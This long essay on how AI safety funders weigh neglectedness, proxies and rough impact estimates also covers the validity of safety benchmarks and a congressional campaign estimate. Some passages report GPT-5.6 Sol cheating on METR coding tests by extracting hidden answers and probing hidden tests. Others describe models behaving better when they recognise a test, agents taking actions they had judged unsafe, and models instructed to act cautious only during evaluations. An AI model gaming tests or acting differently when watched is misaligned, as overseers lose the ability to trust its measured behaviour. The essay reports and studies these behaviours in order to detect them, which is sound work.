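People who score areas can change the result by redrawing an area's boundary. Suppose it costs the same to help any poor person. Someone could define an area as "helping this one person, who currently gets nothing" and call it infinitely neglected, even though helping that person is no better than helping any other poor person.

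Widening an area can mislead too. Suppose a project would vaccinate 100 people, and a funder redefines the problem to include another 100,000 who live in a war zone where nobody can reach them. The problem's importance rises about a thousandfold and its funding hardly changes. If the funder applies Kwa's range and assumes that tractability falls by at most a hundredfold, the area looks at least ten times better, even though the money would go to the same 100 people. This mistake is easy to make with broad goals such as "making the transition to advanced AI go well", because they include enormous problems that nobody today knows how to influence.

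Another mistake is to define an area broadly when scoring its importance but narrowly when counting the money spent on it. A funder might count all the harm from stolen model weights but only the charitable grants for preventing theft, ignoring what AI companies spend on their own security. The funder can avoid this by defining the area as the work they would pay for, then counting only the good that such work could do and all the money already going to it.

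Even with consistent boundaries, an area's score is an average over good and bad projects. Suppose, in the six-option example, that technical work consists of evaluations, interpretability and security, worth 8, 6 and 12 points, for an average of 8.7. The advocacy area contains the campaign worth 15 and two others worth 1 and 2, for an average of 6. A funder who first picks the area with the higher average will choose technical work, where the best project is security at 12 points, and miss the campaign worth 15. It would be safer to keep two or three areas and compare the best projects from each.

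### What happens to large differences on a small scale

Many people score each factor from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores, as O'Brien and colleagues did with two factors in their survey. With three factors, the product can range from 1 to 125, but the real quantities vary far more. According to Kwa, the scales 80,000 Hours published cover eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for importance, six for neglectedness and four for tractability. Multiplied together, they cover a range of 10^18.

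A small scale makes large differences look small. A rater might give X a 5 for importance and a 2 for neglectedness, and Y a 3 and a 4. Multiplying the scores gives Y 12 and X 10, although an extra dollar does four times as much good in Y. If the rater gave Y a 3 for neglectedness instead, X would rank higher, by 10 to 9.

A funder can avoid this by letting each extra point stand for a factor of ten and adding the scores instead of multiplying them. Importance then scores 2 for X and 1 for Y. The scores for neglectedness are −2.3 and −0.7, the negative logarithms of 200 and 5. X's total is −0.3 and Y's is 0.3. The gap of 0.6 points represents a factor of 10^0.6, or about four, which is the correct ratio.

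### Scores for AI safety research

In 2020 the researcher Critch gave ten areas of AI research a score out of 10 for how much they help to prevent extinction and comparable disasters. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective and did not multiply them. The next table multiplies them for six of the areas, to show how much the 2030 forecast matters.

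| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2020 | Product | Neglect, 2030 forecast | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 56 | 5 | 40 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 48 | 2 | 16 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 5 | 35 | 4 | 28 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they decide) | 3 | 8 | 24 | 7 | 21 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 24 | 3 | 18 |
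| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 18 | 2 | 12 |

Interpretability ranks second of the six areas on the 2020 figures but fifth on the forecast for 2030. The forecast matters more for a student who will need years to become productive. Critch expected some areas to attract more researchers because companies need the work. For example, he gave low scores to making AI systems robust in changing conditions, partly because no company can sell a product that fails outside the laboratory. But if his helpfulness scores already measure the effect of the next contribution, multiplying them by neglect counts neglect twice, which is the critics' objection again.

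*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts that Hendrycks co-wrote, scores research areas from one to three dots on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Honest AI, meaning models that assert only what they hold to be true, received three dots for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability. Work on making models averse to gaining power received the same scores. Research on defending models against deliberately misleading inputs also received three for importance and two for tractability, but only one for neglectedness because so many people already worked on it. Most areas received full marks for importance, so neglectedness decided much of the ranking.

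Transparency research, which includes interpretability, received three dots for importance but only one each for neglectedness and tractability. Hendrycks noted that it had a large community and tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the US defence research agency, but few solid results. Two years earlier, Critch had rated interpretability 6 out of 10 for neglect. The field had grown in between, but Hendrycks and Critch may also have defined it differently. It looks much less crowded if one counts only work aimed at preventing disasters rather than all research on explaining AI decisions.

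In a more recent example, Dickens favoured advocacy over policy research, partly because he estimated that there were three researchers for every advocate. If the two kinds of work were equally important and tractable, an extra advocate would achieve three times as much as an extra researcher. But that advantage would disappear if research were three times as tractable, and a difference of that size is well within Kwa's range. The argument therefore depends more on Dickens's other claim, that research takes too long to produce benefits.

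The AI industry spent about $105 million on federal lobbying in the United States in 2025, while the action fund of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, spent $310,000. This gap suggests that safety advocacy is neglected, but also that it is less tractable, because advocates face opponents who can outspend them hundreds of times over. Advocates also need researchers to work out what they should ask for, so the value of advocacy depends on how much research is being done, and vice versa.

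### How neglected is AI safety now?

The money is growing quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a platform for public grant proposals maintains, gives these figures as of 1 November 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
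| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |

These add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough, and they count some money twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Without the OpenAI Foundation and Astralis, the total still grows about 2.7 times. The totals also leave out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety work, and gifts such as the $250 million of computing that Nvidia promised to British researchers over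 five years.

If returns are logarithmic and R is annual spending, a dollar in 2026 does less than a third as much good as a dollar in 2025. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because old research remains useful and total spending to date may be a better measure of R. Manifund's database has recorded $3.5 billion in AI safety funding. Another $1.85 billion would raise that total by about half and cut the value of the next dollar by about a third. The work may also have become more important as AI systems became more capable, which would offset some of the fall.

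Further growth could be much larger. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) warns of a possible "funding shock" and cites an estimate of $37–100 billion a year in potential philanthropic spending, only part of which would go to AI safety. For now, most of the money comes from a few funders. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had long been in the field. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, so a project that it cannot or will not support may be neglected even if the field is not.

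The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly. Rough estimates put about 600 people in full-time technical work in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and 500 in governance and other non-technical work, up from 100. Someone still using the 2022 figures would therefore badly overestimate how neglected governance is.

A person choosing a career should look at the number of people working in an area more than at its funding. Suppose progress depends equally on both, so that effective resources are the square root of money times people. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra worker is then I × k / (2 × number of workers). On this simple model, the boom in funding makes the next dollar less valuable but doesn't change the value of the next researcher. Funders have started to pay for more people. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million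 by November, mostly in 2026 and many of them to people changing careers.

Subfields differ much more than these totals suggest. At the three main machine learning conferences, safety papers rose from 9 in 2019, or 0.3% of all accepted papers, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, with one conference still to come. A language model sorted the 2,328 safety papers from those years by title and abstract:

| Subfield | Papers, 2019–2026 |
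|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Resistance to misleading inputs | 298 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Agent foundations | 27 |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | 9 |

Critch's forecasts look accurate so far, since interpretability is no longer neglected by the standards of AI safety and agent foundations still is. These conferences have one paper on control for every 73 on interpretability, but researchers publish much of their safety work elsewhere, so the real gap is probably smaller.

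Small projects can also lack money in a well-funded field. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. Its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. In 2026, grantmaking.ai shared $1 million among 33 of 581 applications, although its reviewers had endorsed 91. At least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Some may have found money elsewhere, but a funder looking for neglected work could start by asking grantmaking.ai for a list of these projects.

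## Measuring something else in place of impact

People who hand out mosquito nets can count malaria cases before and after, but there is nothing comparable to count when someone makes an AI catastrophe slightly less likely. AI safety funders therefore use proxies for impact that they can measure, such as papers, citations or test scores. Neglectedness is also a proxy when a funder uses it to guess how much the next dollar will do.

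A proxy helps only if it rises and falls with impact. A funder who can't measure impact can't check this directly, but they can write out the steps by which the thing they count would lower the risk, and ask how likely each step is. Charities call this account of the steps a theory of change.

### From a published paper to a lower risk

A funder who counts papers has not checked whether they lower the risk of disaster. A paper on catching AI models that deceive their users, for example, lowers that risk only if the method works, developers hear of it, at least one of them adopts it, the method still works on more capable models, and the deception it catches would otherwise have led to serious harm. If another team would have published the same method six months later, the paper has only made it available six months sooner.

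Other proxies leave fewer steps unchecked:

| What the funder counts | Examples | What still has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Papers, meetings with legislators | The work is sound, the right people notice it, they act on it, and their action prevents harm |
| Uptake | Citations, edits to a bill, adoption by an AI company | The work is sound, and using it prevents harm |
| Intermediate results | Benchmark scores, performance on a test task | The test resembles the real problem, developers use the method, and using it prevents harm |

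Uptake and intermediate results are evidence about different steps between research and its impact. Companies may adopt a method that does nothing or even does harm, and may not use one that does well on a test, so a funder learns more from some evidence of each than from a lot of evidence of one. Citations are weak evidence of uptake, since researchers also cite papers they disagree with or have barely read.

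One AI policy advocate suggests that funders count meetings with politicians, events that many of them attend, favourable news mentions, endorsements in press releases from Congressional offices, and edits to bills. An edit to a bill is much closer to the goal than a meeting, because it shows that someone with power acted. The bill still has to pass, an agency has to enforce it, and companies have to change what they do.

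The measures closest to the goal usually give the fewest data points. Suppose one group wins two edits a year on average and another wins four. If edits arrive at random, the weaker group will match or beat the stronger one in about 27% of years, so a funder who judges them on one year's edits will often get the order wrong. Counting meetings would give the funder plenty of data, but meetings matter less.

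In the six-option example, suppose the five listed projects publish at these rates:

| Option | Papers a year | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| B. Interpretability | 9 | 6 |
| A. Evaluations | 7 | 8 |
| D. Training researchers | 5 | 9 |
| F. Security of model weights | 2 | 12 |
| C. Advocacy | 0 | 15 |

A funder who counts papers picks interpretability and gets 6 points instead of 15. Choosing a project at random would bring 10 on average. These invented figures are extreme, since the paper counts rank the projects in exactly the wrong order, but real projects also differ in how much they publish. Campaigners don't write papers, and a security team may have good reasons to keep its results secret. Paper counts are more useful for comparing two similar interpretability teams.

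### The price of a minute's attention

In September 2025, Manifund's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* proposed a single measure for videos about AI risk. Its authors started with videos because the figures were the easiest to gather. They wanted to know how many quality-adjusted viewer minutes each channel produced per dollar:

**Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × agreement with the message**

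Fidelity means how well the video gets its message across. Suppose a 20-minute video costs $10,000 and gets 100,000 views, and the average viewer watches 40% of it. That makes 800,000 viewer minutes, or 80 per dollar. If a rater gives the audience 0.5, fidelity 0.8 and agreement 1, multiplying by these ratings reduces the figure to 32.

The first three factors come from YouTube, but the other three are matters of opinion and can easily decide the result. One maker of short clips rated their own work 0.45 for fidelity, compared with 0.1 in the Manifund estimate. That change alone makes the clips look four and a half times as cost-effective.

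Readers also objected that the measure leaves out a video's effect on viewers. One pointed out that YouTube records exposure but not whether viewers understood or believed anything. Another thought viewer minutes were the wrong proxy for anyone who wants viewers to act. Both seem right. A video that a million people watch for ten minutes would score higher than a lecture that leads three engineers to switch careers, even if the video changed nothing. A funder would learn more by asking new researchers and policy staff what first interested them in AI risk, although the answers would come years later.

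People can also misuse an accurate proxy. Mox, an organisation planning a paid three-month fellowship for twenty new video creators, argued for it partly by citing the roughly 120 viewer minutes per dollar that AI safety videos bring in. This is an average for existing channels, with no adjustment for quality. A funder needs to know what twenty newcomers would add, and newcomers may well attract far fewer viewers per dollar. Averages can also lead funders to undervalue a channel. Rational Animations came low in Manifund's ranking because it spends so much, but a funder can't infer from this what the channel would do with its next dollar.

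### What an imperfect proxy is worth

A proxy can be quite inaccurate and still be better than guessing. Suppose a funder has 100 options. Impact and the proxy are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes how impact changes with the proxy on average. If r is the correlation between them, and both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, then:

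**Average impact of the chosen option = r × average proxy score of the chosen option**

The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the proxy's correlation with impact is 0.5, the option with the best proxy score will on average be about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in impact, compared with 2.5 for the best option by impact. The top-scoring option is usually both good and lucky, and here luck accounts for three-quarters of its lead over the average proxy score. The funder does about as well as someone who can judge impact perfectly but has only six options.

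Each extra step between proxy and impact lowers the correlation. If each step depends only on the one before it, the correlations multiply. In this table every step has a correlation of 0.7 with the next:

| Steps from proxy to impact | Overall correlation | Average impact of the top option of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

A proxy four steps away captures only about a quarter of the possible gain, even though each step looks fairly reliable on its own.

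A funder can do much better by using the proxy to shorten the list than by using it to pick the winner. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, and the funder keeps the ten options out of 100 with the best proxy scores, then studies those ten closely enough to find the best. That option would be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of all 100. A real study would be less accurate, so the gain would be smaller, but the funder would have to study only ten options.

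### When people aim at the measure

These calculations assume that nobody changes their behaviour because of the measure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen:

- Regressional: the top scorers are partly lucky, as in the calculation above. This happens even if nobody tries to influence the score.
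- Extremal: the proxy tracks impact in the usual range but not at the extremes. Five good papers a year may be a sign of a productive researcher, while fifty suggest that something is wrong.
- Causal: the proxy and impact go together for some other reason, so raising the proxy has no effect on impact. If good researchers happen to get more invitations to speak, paying for more talks won't make anyone a better researcher.
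- Adversarial: people who want something else learn to score well. An applicant can describe ordinary AI research as safety research because a funder pays for safety.

Regressional error still leaves some gain, at least with bell curves. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the gain can vanish with other kinds of error. The paper is about training language models with a learned score as a stand-in for what people want, but one of its results applies to anyone who picks options with high scores. That result treats the score as true value plus an unrelated error. The outcome depends on whether the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than a bell curve allows.

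If the error has a heavy tail and true value has a light enough one, the average value of the options that qualify falls back to the average of all options as the required score becomes very high. If the error's tail is light enough, raising the required score keeps improving the average value of the options that qualify, without limit if there is no limit to how good an option can be.

An invented example shows why. Half of all projects are worth 10 points and the rest are worth nothing, so a random project is worth 5 on average. In the middle column, the chance that a project's score exceeds its value by more than x points is 1/x² (for x of at least 1). In the last column, the errors in the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.

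| Score required | Average value, heavy-tailed error | Average value, bell-curve error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 10.0 |

If the error in a score is heavy-tailed, a project worth 10 and a worthless project both need an enormous error to score 100, so a score of 100 is little help in telling them apart. A score of 12 is much better evidence, because the worthless project needs an error of 12 to reach it and the project worth 10 needs an error of only 2.

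Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two models used in training looked light-tailed. A funder's measures probably have heavier tails, since a few videos and papers get most of the views and citations, often for reasons unrelated to their effect on risk. The theorem also assumes that the error is independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. One simple protection is to cap the score. In the example, a funder who treats every score of 12 or more as equal, and picks among those projects at random, gets 9.7 points on average, compared with 5.5 for a funder who accepts only a score of 100.

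### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. It has construct validity if the score is good evidence about the thing it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the papers introducing them offered evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

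A safety benchmark can turn out to measure a model's general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*. They combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and common sense, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. Then they checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark correlated with their ranking on capability. Higher safety scores always mean safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models look less safe.

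| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Calibration error | Knowing how likely an answer is to be right | 20% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −67% |
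| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

In a study by Ren and colleagues, scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked model capability. Developers will probably raise those scores anyway as they build better models, so a grant that raises one may have little counterfactual impact. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety, and they list grant applications among its causes.

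A benchmark can be useful even if it correlates highly with capability. The Brier score, another measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, yet it can fairly compare two calibration methods applied to the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such limited uses once a benchmark becomes popular. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good; the results of coin tosses don't correlate with capability either.

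Another problem is that safety benchmarks on the same subject often rank models quite differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, after running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouping the benchmarks by subject. Two benchmarks were more likely to rank the models similarly if they shared a scoring format, such as having another AI system mark the answers, than if they shared a subject. Desai and colleagues note that weak agreement may also mean that a subject such as bias has several distinct parts.

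BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests.

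A single safety score can also hide a trade-off. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. One underlying trait explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three traits (strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context) explained 77%. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful. A project could therefore improve the refusal scores just by making models refuse more requests of every kind.

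For AI agents, which act as well as answer, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that even an empty strategy can score well. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of them are unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If p is the share of unsafe records, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores:

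**F1 = 2p / (1 + p) = 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.69**

Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. A funder who rewarded this score could pay for a model that had learned nothing.

Wang and colleagues also found that three agent benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, where agents score well by not completing harmful tasks, and last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's main score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from trying and failing, so a weak model may look safe because it is incompetent. Agents that judge actions well may also still act badly. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports several benchmarks on which agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway.

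Even a valid score may not be proportional to harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass or fail rates, which ignore how bad each failure is. They suggest at least allowing for how often people make each kind of request. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. In a large collection of real conversations, hateful requests are nearly three times as common as those about self-harm, so the model would answer about six hateful requests for every one about self-harm. A funder would still have to judge which kind of answer does more damage.

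### One test, three answers

Sometimes a measure depends on a choice that most readers never see. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 while measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

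The model often cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In other cases it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
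| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

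METR considers none of the three figures robust. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure is about 24 times as large, which would amount to about a year and a half of progress if time horizons doubled every four months. A difference that large could change which projects a funder thinks there is time for. METR instead used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

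### Choosing a test task close to the problem

Researchers have to measure something to know whether they are making progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now picks problems that stand between today's AI and a good outcome from much more powerful AI, and measures its progress on proxy tasks.

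*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) illustrates this with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would with real users, which makes the test misleading. Researchers can try to prevent this by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. This simple technique worked better here than more complex methods. Researchers might have missed this if they had judged methods by how much insight they seemed to give.

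The chain from this task to lower risk is fairly short. If steering works, testers see how the model really behaves, the developer fixes the problems they find or delays the release, and fewer people come to harm. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives a similar theory of change for such work, which is to quickly build tools to monitor and control models, and estimates that 30 to 60 people work on it full time.

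But proxy tasks can mislead too. Steering might stop a model from mentioning that it is being tested without stopping it from noticing. A reviewer who broadly supported the team's change of direction warned that the harder researchers work on a proxy task, the more it tends to diverge from the goal.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to asking for a theory of change, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. This is a good reason for a large funder to set aside some money for research that nobody can measure yet. But it doesn't help the funder choose among such projects, and long-term research is worth less if AI comes soon, as interpretability is in the six-option example.

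### Testing a proxy before relying on it

Before using a proxy, a funder should describe a realistic case in which the proxy rises and impact doesn't. For example, a group judged by how many meetings it holds with legislators could hold fifty with legislators who already agree with it. A developer judged by its model's refusal rate could train the model to refuse everything. If such a case would be easy to bring about, and applicants would gain from doing so, the funder shouldn't tie money to that proxy, though it may still be useful as background information.

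A fall in recorded incidents can look like good news even when safety hasn't improved. METR took some comfort from the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it. If future models misbehave much less, METR says it could become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. A funder who counts incidents therefore also needs to know how well people are looking for them.

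A funder can also check a proxy against past grants. Desai and colleagues tested BBQ by asking whether its results agreed better with other tests of bias or with tests of something else. Similarly, the funder could ask whether past projects' citation counts agree better with experts' later views of how useful the projects were or with the size of each team. The funder should choose the projects at random, because checking only the most successful ones would hide the cases where the proxy failed.

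Using several proxies also helps, provided they go wrong for different reasons. If three proxies each have a correlation of 0.5 with impact and their errors are unrelated, their average has a correlation of 0.71. The option that scores highest out of 100 on that average has an expected impact 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.25 for a single proxy. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the figure is only 1.45. Papers, citations and conference talks probably share most of their errors, since all three depend on what academics like. A funder would learn more by combining one of them with a test result and a report from someone who tried to use the work.

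People who know about a check can also prepare for it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extra cautious during tests, sometimes only on certain questions. They then looked for odd patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. This method caught at least 80% of the models that were cautious only on certain questions, and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. If one model in twenty were faking in this way, only about 30% of those flagged would be fakers, so a flag would justify investigating a model but wouldn't prove that it was faking.

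A proxy should have an expiry date. ANLI, a set of language questions that researchers wrote to fool the best models of the time, may once have measured something other than general capability, but in 2024 Ren and colleagues found an 81.5% correlation between the two. A funder could review each proxy once a year, or sooner if nearly every applicant scores well on it, a new kind of model appears, or applicants start to mention their score in the first paragraph of their applications.

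## Making rough estimates and correcting them

A funder who finds rankings and proxies too crude can do a short version of the full calculation instead. They list the few steps by which a project would reduce risk, put a number on each, and multiply the numbers to estimate how much risk a dollar or a year of work removes. This may take only an afternoon. But the answer can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the projects that look best tend to be the ones whose impact the funder has overestimated most, so the funder should correct the estimates before comparing them.

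### A unit for small changes in risk

Most projects change the chance of catastrophe so little that percentages are awkward, so some people use microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad and as permanent. Others use basis points, each of which is 0.01 percentage points, or 100 microdooms. In the first section's invented figures, each of the second 500 researchers cut the risk of disaster by 0.004 percentage points, or 40 microdooms.

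A short calculation can estimate how much one career reduces the risk. It assumes that a field of 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points compared with a field of one, and that returns are logarithmic. One more person then cuts the risk by 0.2 / (ln 100,000 × the current number of people). With 350 people in the field, that is about 50 microdooms, or 50 in a million. With 1,100, roughly the number in 2025, it is about 16, or less than one microdoom for each year of a 20-year career. The result is proportional to the assumed 20 points, and nobody knows the true figure.

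Two people can also agree about a project and still count different numbers of microdooms, because the unit covers risk over all time. Suppose a project lowers the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade by one in a million. Someone who expects the danger to end with the decade counts a full microdoom, while someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of a later catastrophe anyway counts half.

### One estimate, step by step

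Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the largest AI models. When he announced his run for Congress in October 2025, Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* estimated what a donation to his campaign would achieve.

Extra votes matter only if Bores would otherwise lose narrowly. As a first guess, Neyman treated every winning margin from 0 to 30 points as equally likely, which gives a 1 in 30 chance of a margin under one point. He put the chance that Bores would be one of the top two at two-thirds, and the chance that he would be the loser of the two at a half. That makes 1 in 90. A slightly more detailed model gave 1.45%, and with about 90,000 voters this became a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes. The rest of the estimate is multiplication:

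| Step | Neyman's figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes | 1.6% | |
| Cost of one more vote | $300 | $190,000 per percentage point of winning |
| Early money attracts endorsements | 2.5 times as valuable on launch day | about $75,000 |
| An opposing group may spend more in response | 10% less effective | about $85,000 |
| Difference in risk between wise and unwise US government decisions on AI | 5 percentage points | |
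| Congress's share of those decisions | 10% | |
| Improvement in Congress on AI with Bores there | 2% | |
| Allowance for other roles he might hold later | 2 times | 200 microdooms for a win |

So $85,000 buys one percentage point of a win worth 200 microdooms, which is 2 microdooms at $42,500 each. A reader converted this to $4–5 million per basis point and compared it with the $100 million they had seen others treat as a good price.

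Political donations are public, and Neyman also feared that they could keep a donor from getting a government job. To account for this, he multiplied the chance that a donor would want such a job by how much good they would do in it, relative to the good of Bores winning. He thought a technical researcher should give $7,000 if the product was below 2%, and he estimated that it was no more than about 0.3% for a typical one. For governance researchers the threshold was 1%, and he thought the decision was close for many of them.

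Because the inputs multiply, doubling any of them doubles or halves the answer. The input that matters most is therefore the one that could be furthest from the truth. *Epistemic spot check* rebuilt the first half of the model with ranges in place of most of the single figures, and found that the cost of a vote mattered by far the most. Neyman had estimated $100 per vote for a typical primary, mostly from figures that experts mention casually, then tripled it for New York. The rebuilt model's 50% range for this cost spanned a factor of ten. Its 50% range for the price of one percentage point ran from $36,000 to $380,000, compared with Neyman's $40,000 to $170,000. The best way to improve the result would have been another five to ten hours of research on the cost of a vote.

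If one input could be off by a factor of 10 and three others by a factor of 1.5 each, and the errors are unrelated, their product could be off by a factor of about 11. Removing all the error from the three better inputs would only reduce this to 10, while narrowing the worst input's error to a factor of 3 would reduce it to less than 4.

The worst input in the full estimate is probably the 2%, because nobody can look up how much one member improves Congress. If the true figure is 0.2%, a microdoom costs $425,000 instead of $42,500, and researching the price of votes won't reveal the mistake.

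### What the election tested

Two months before the primary, Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%. But he now estimated that a $3,500 donation would increase that chance by only a little over 0.01 percentage points, compared with about 0.04 on launch day. The effect was smaller partly because the time for impressing endorsers had passed, as he had expected. More money was also entering the race than he had foreseen, so he now thought $3,500 would win only about five votes, at $700 each. A closer race partly offset the smaller number of votes.

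Neyman had treated spending by the opposing group, Leading the Future, only as a downside. By April it had spent about $2.5 million on attack ads, and he believed the ads had helped Bores by bringing him national news coverage. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* puts total spending on the race by such outside groups at $27 million.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39% (Jewish Insider, *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race*, 2026). The gap was about 4,300 votes, so a few extra donations would not have changed the result. The loss is consistent with the estimate, under which Bores was always more likely to lose than win. A donor can learn more by checking the estimate's inputs. Neyman had guessed that Lasher would win by ten points, but he won by four, and turnout was about a fifth higher than Neyman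 assumed. Those guesses were reasonable, but the election result does not show whether the 2% was right.

### Six people, nine grants

A second person's estimate helps show how far to trust the first. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to judge the counterfactual impact of nine grants from the funder now called Coefficient Giving. They estimated how many times more valuable one grant was than another, usually as a range they were 90% sure of.

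Most participants made their estimates in two ways. They compared grants two at a time in an app. They also built a tree, comparing each grant with a typical one of its kind, and the typical grants with a year's work by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. Then they looked at both sets of answers and gave a best guess. About a month later, most of them discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again.

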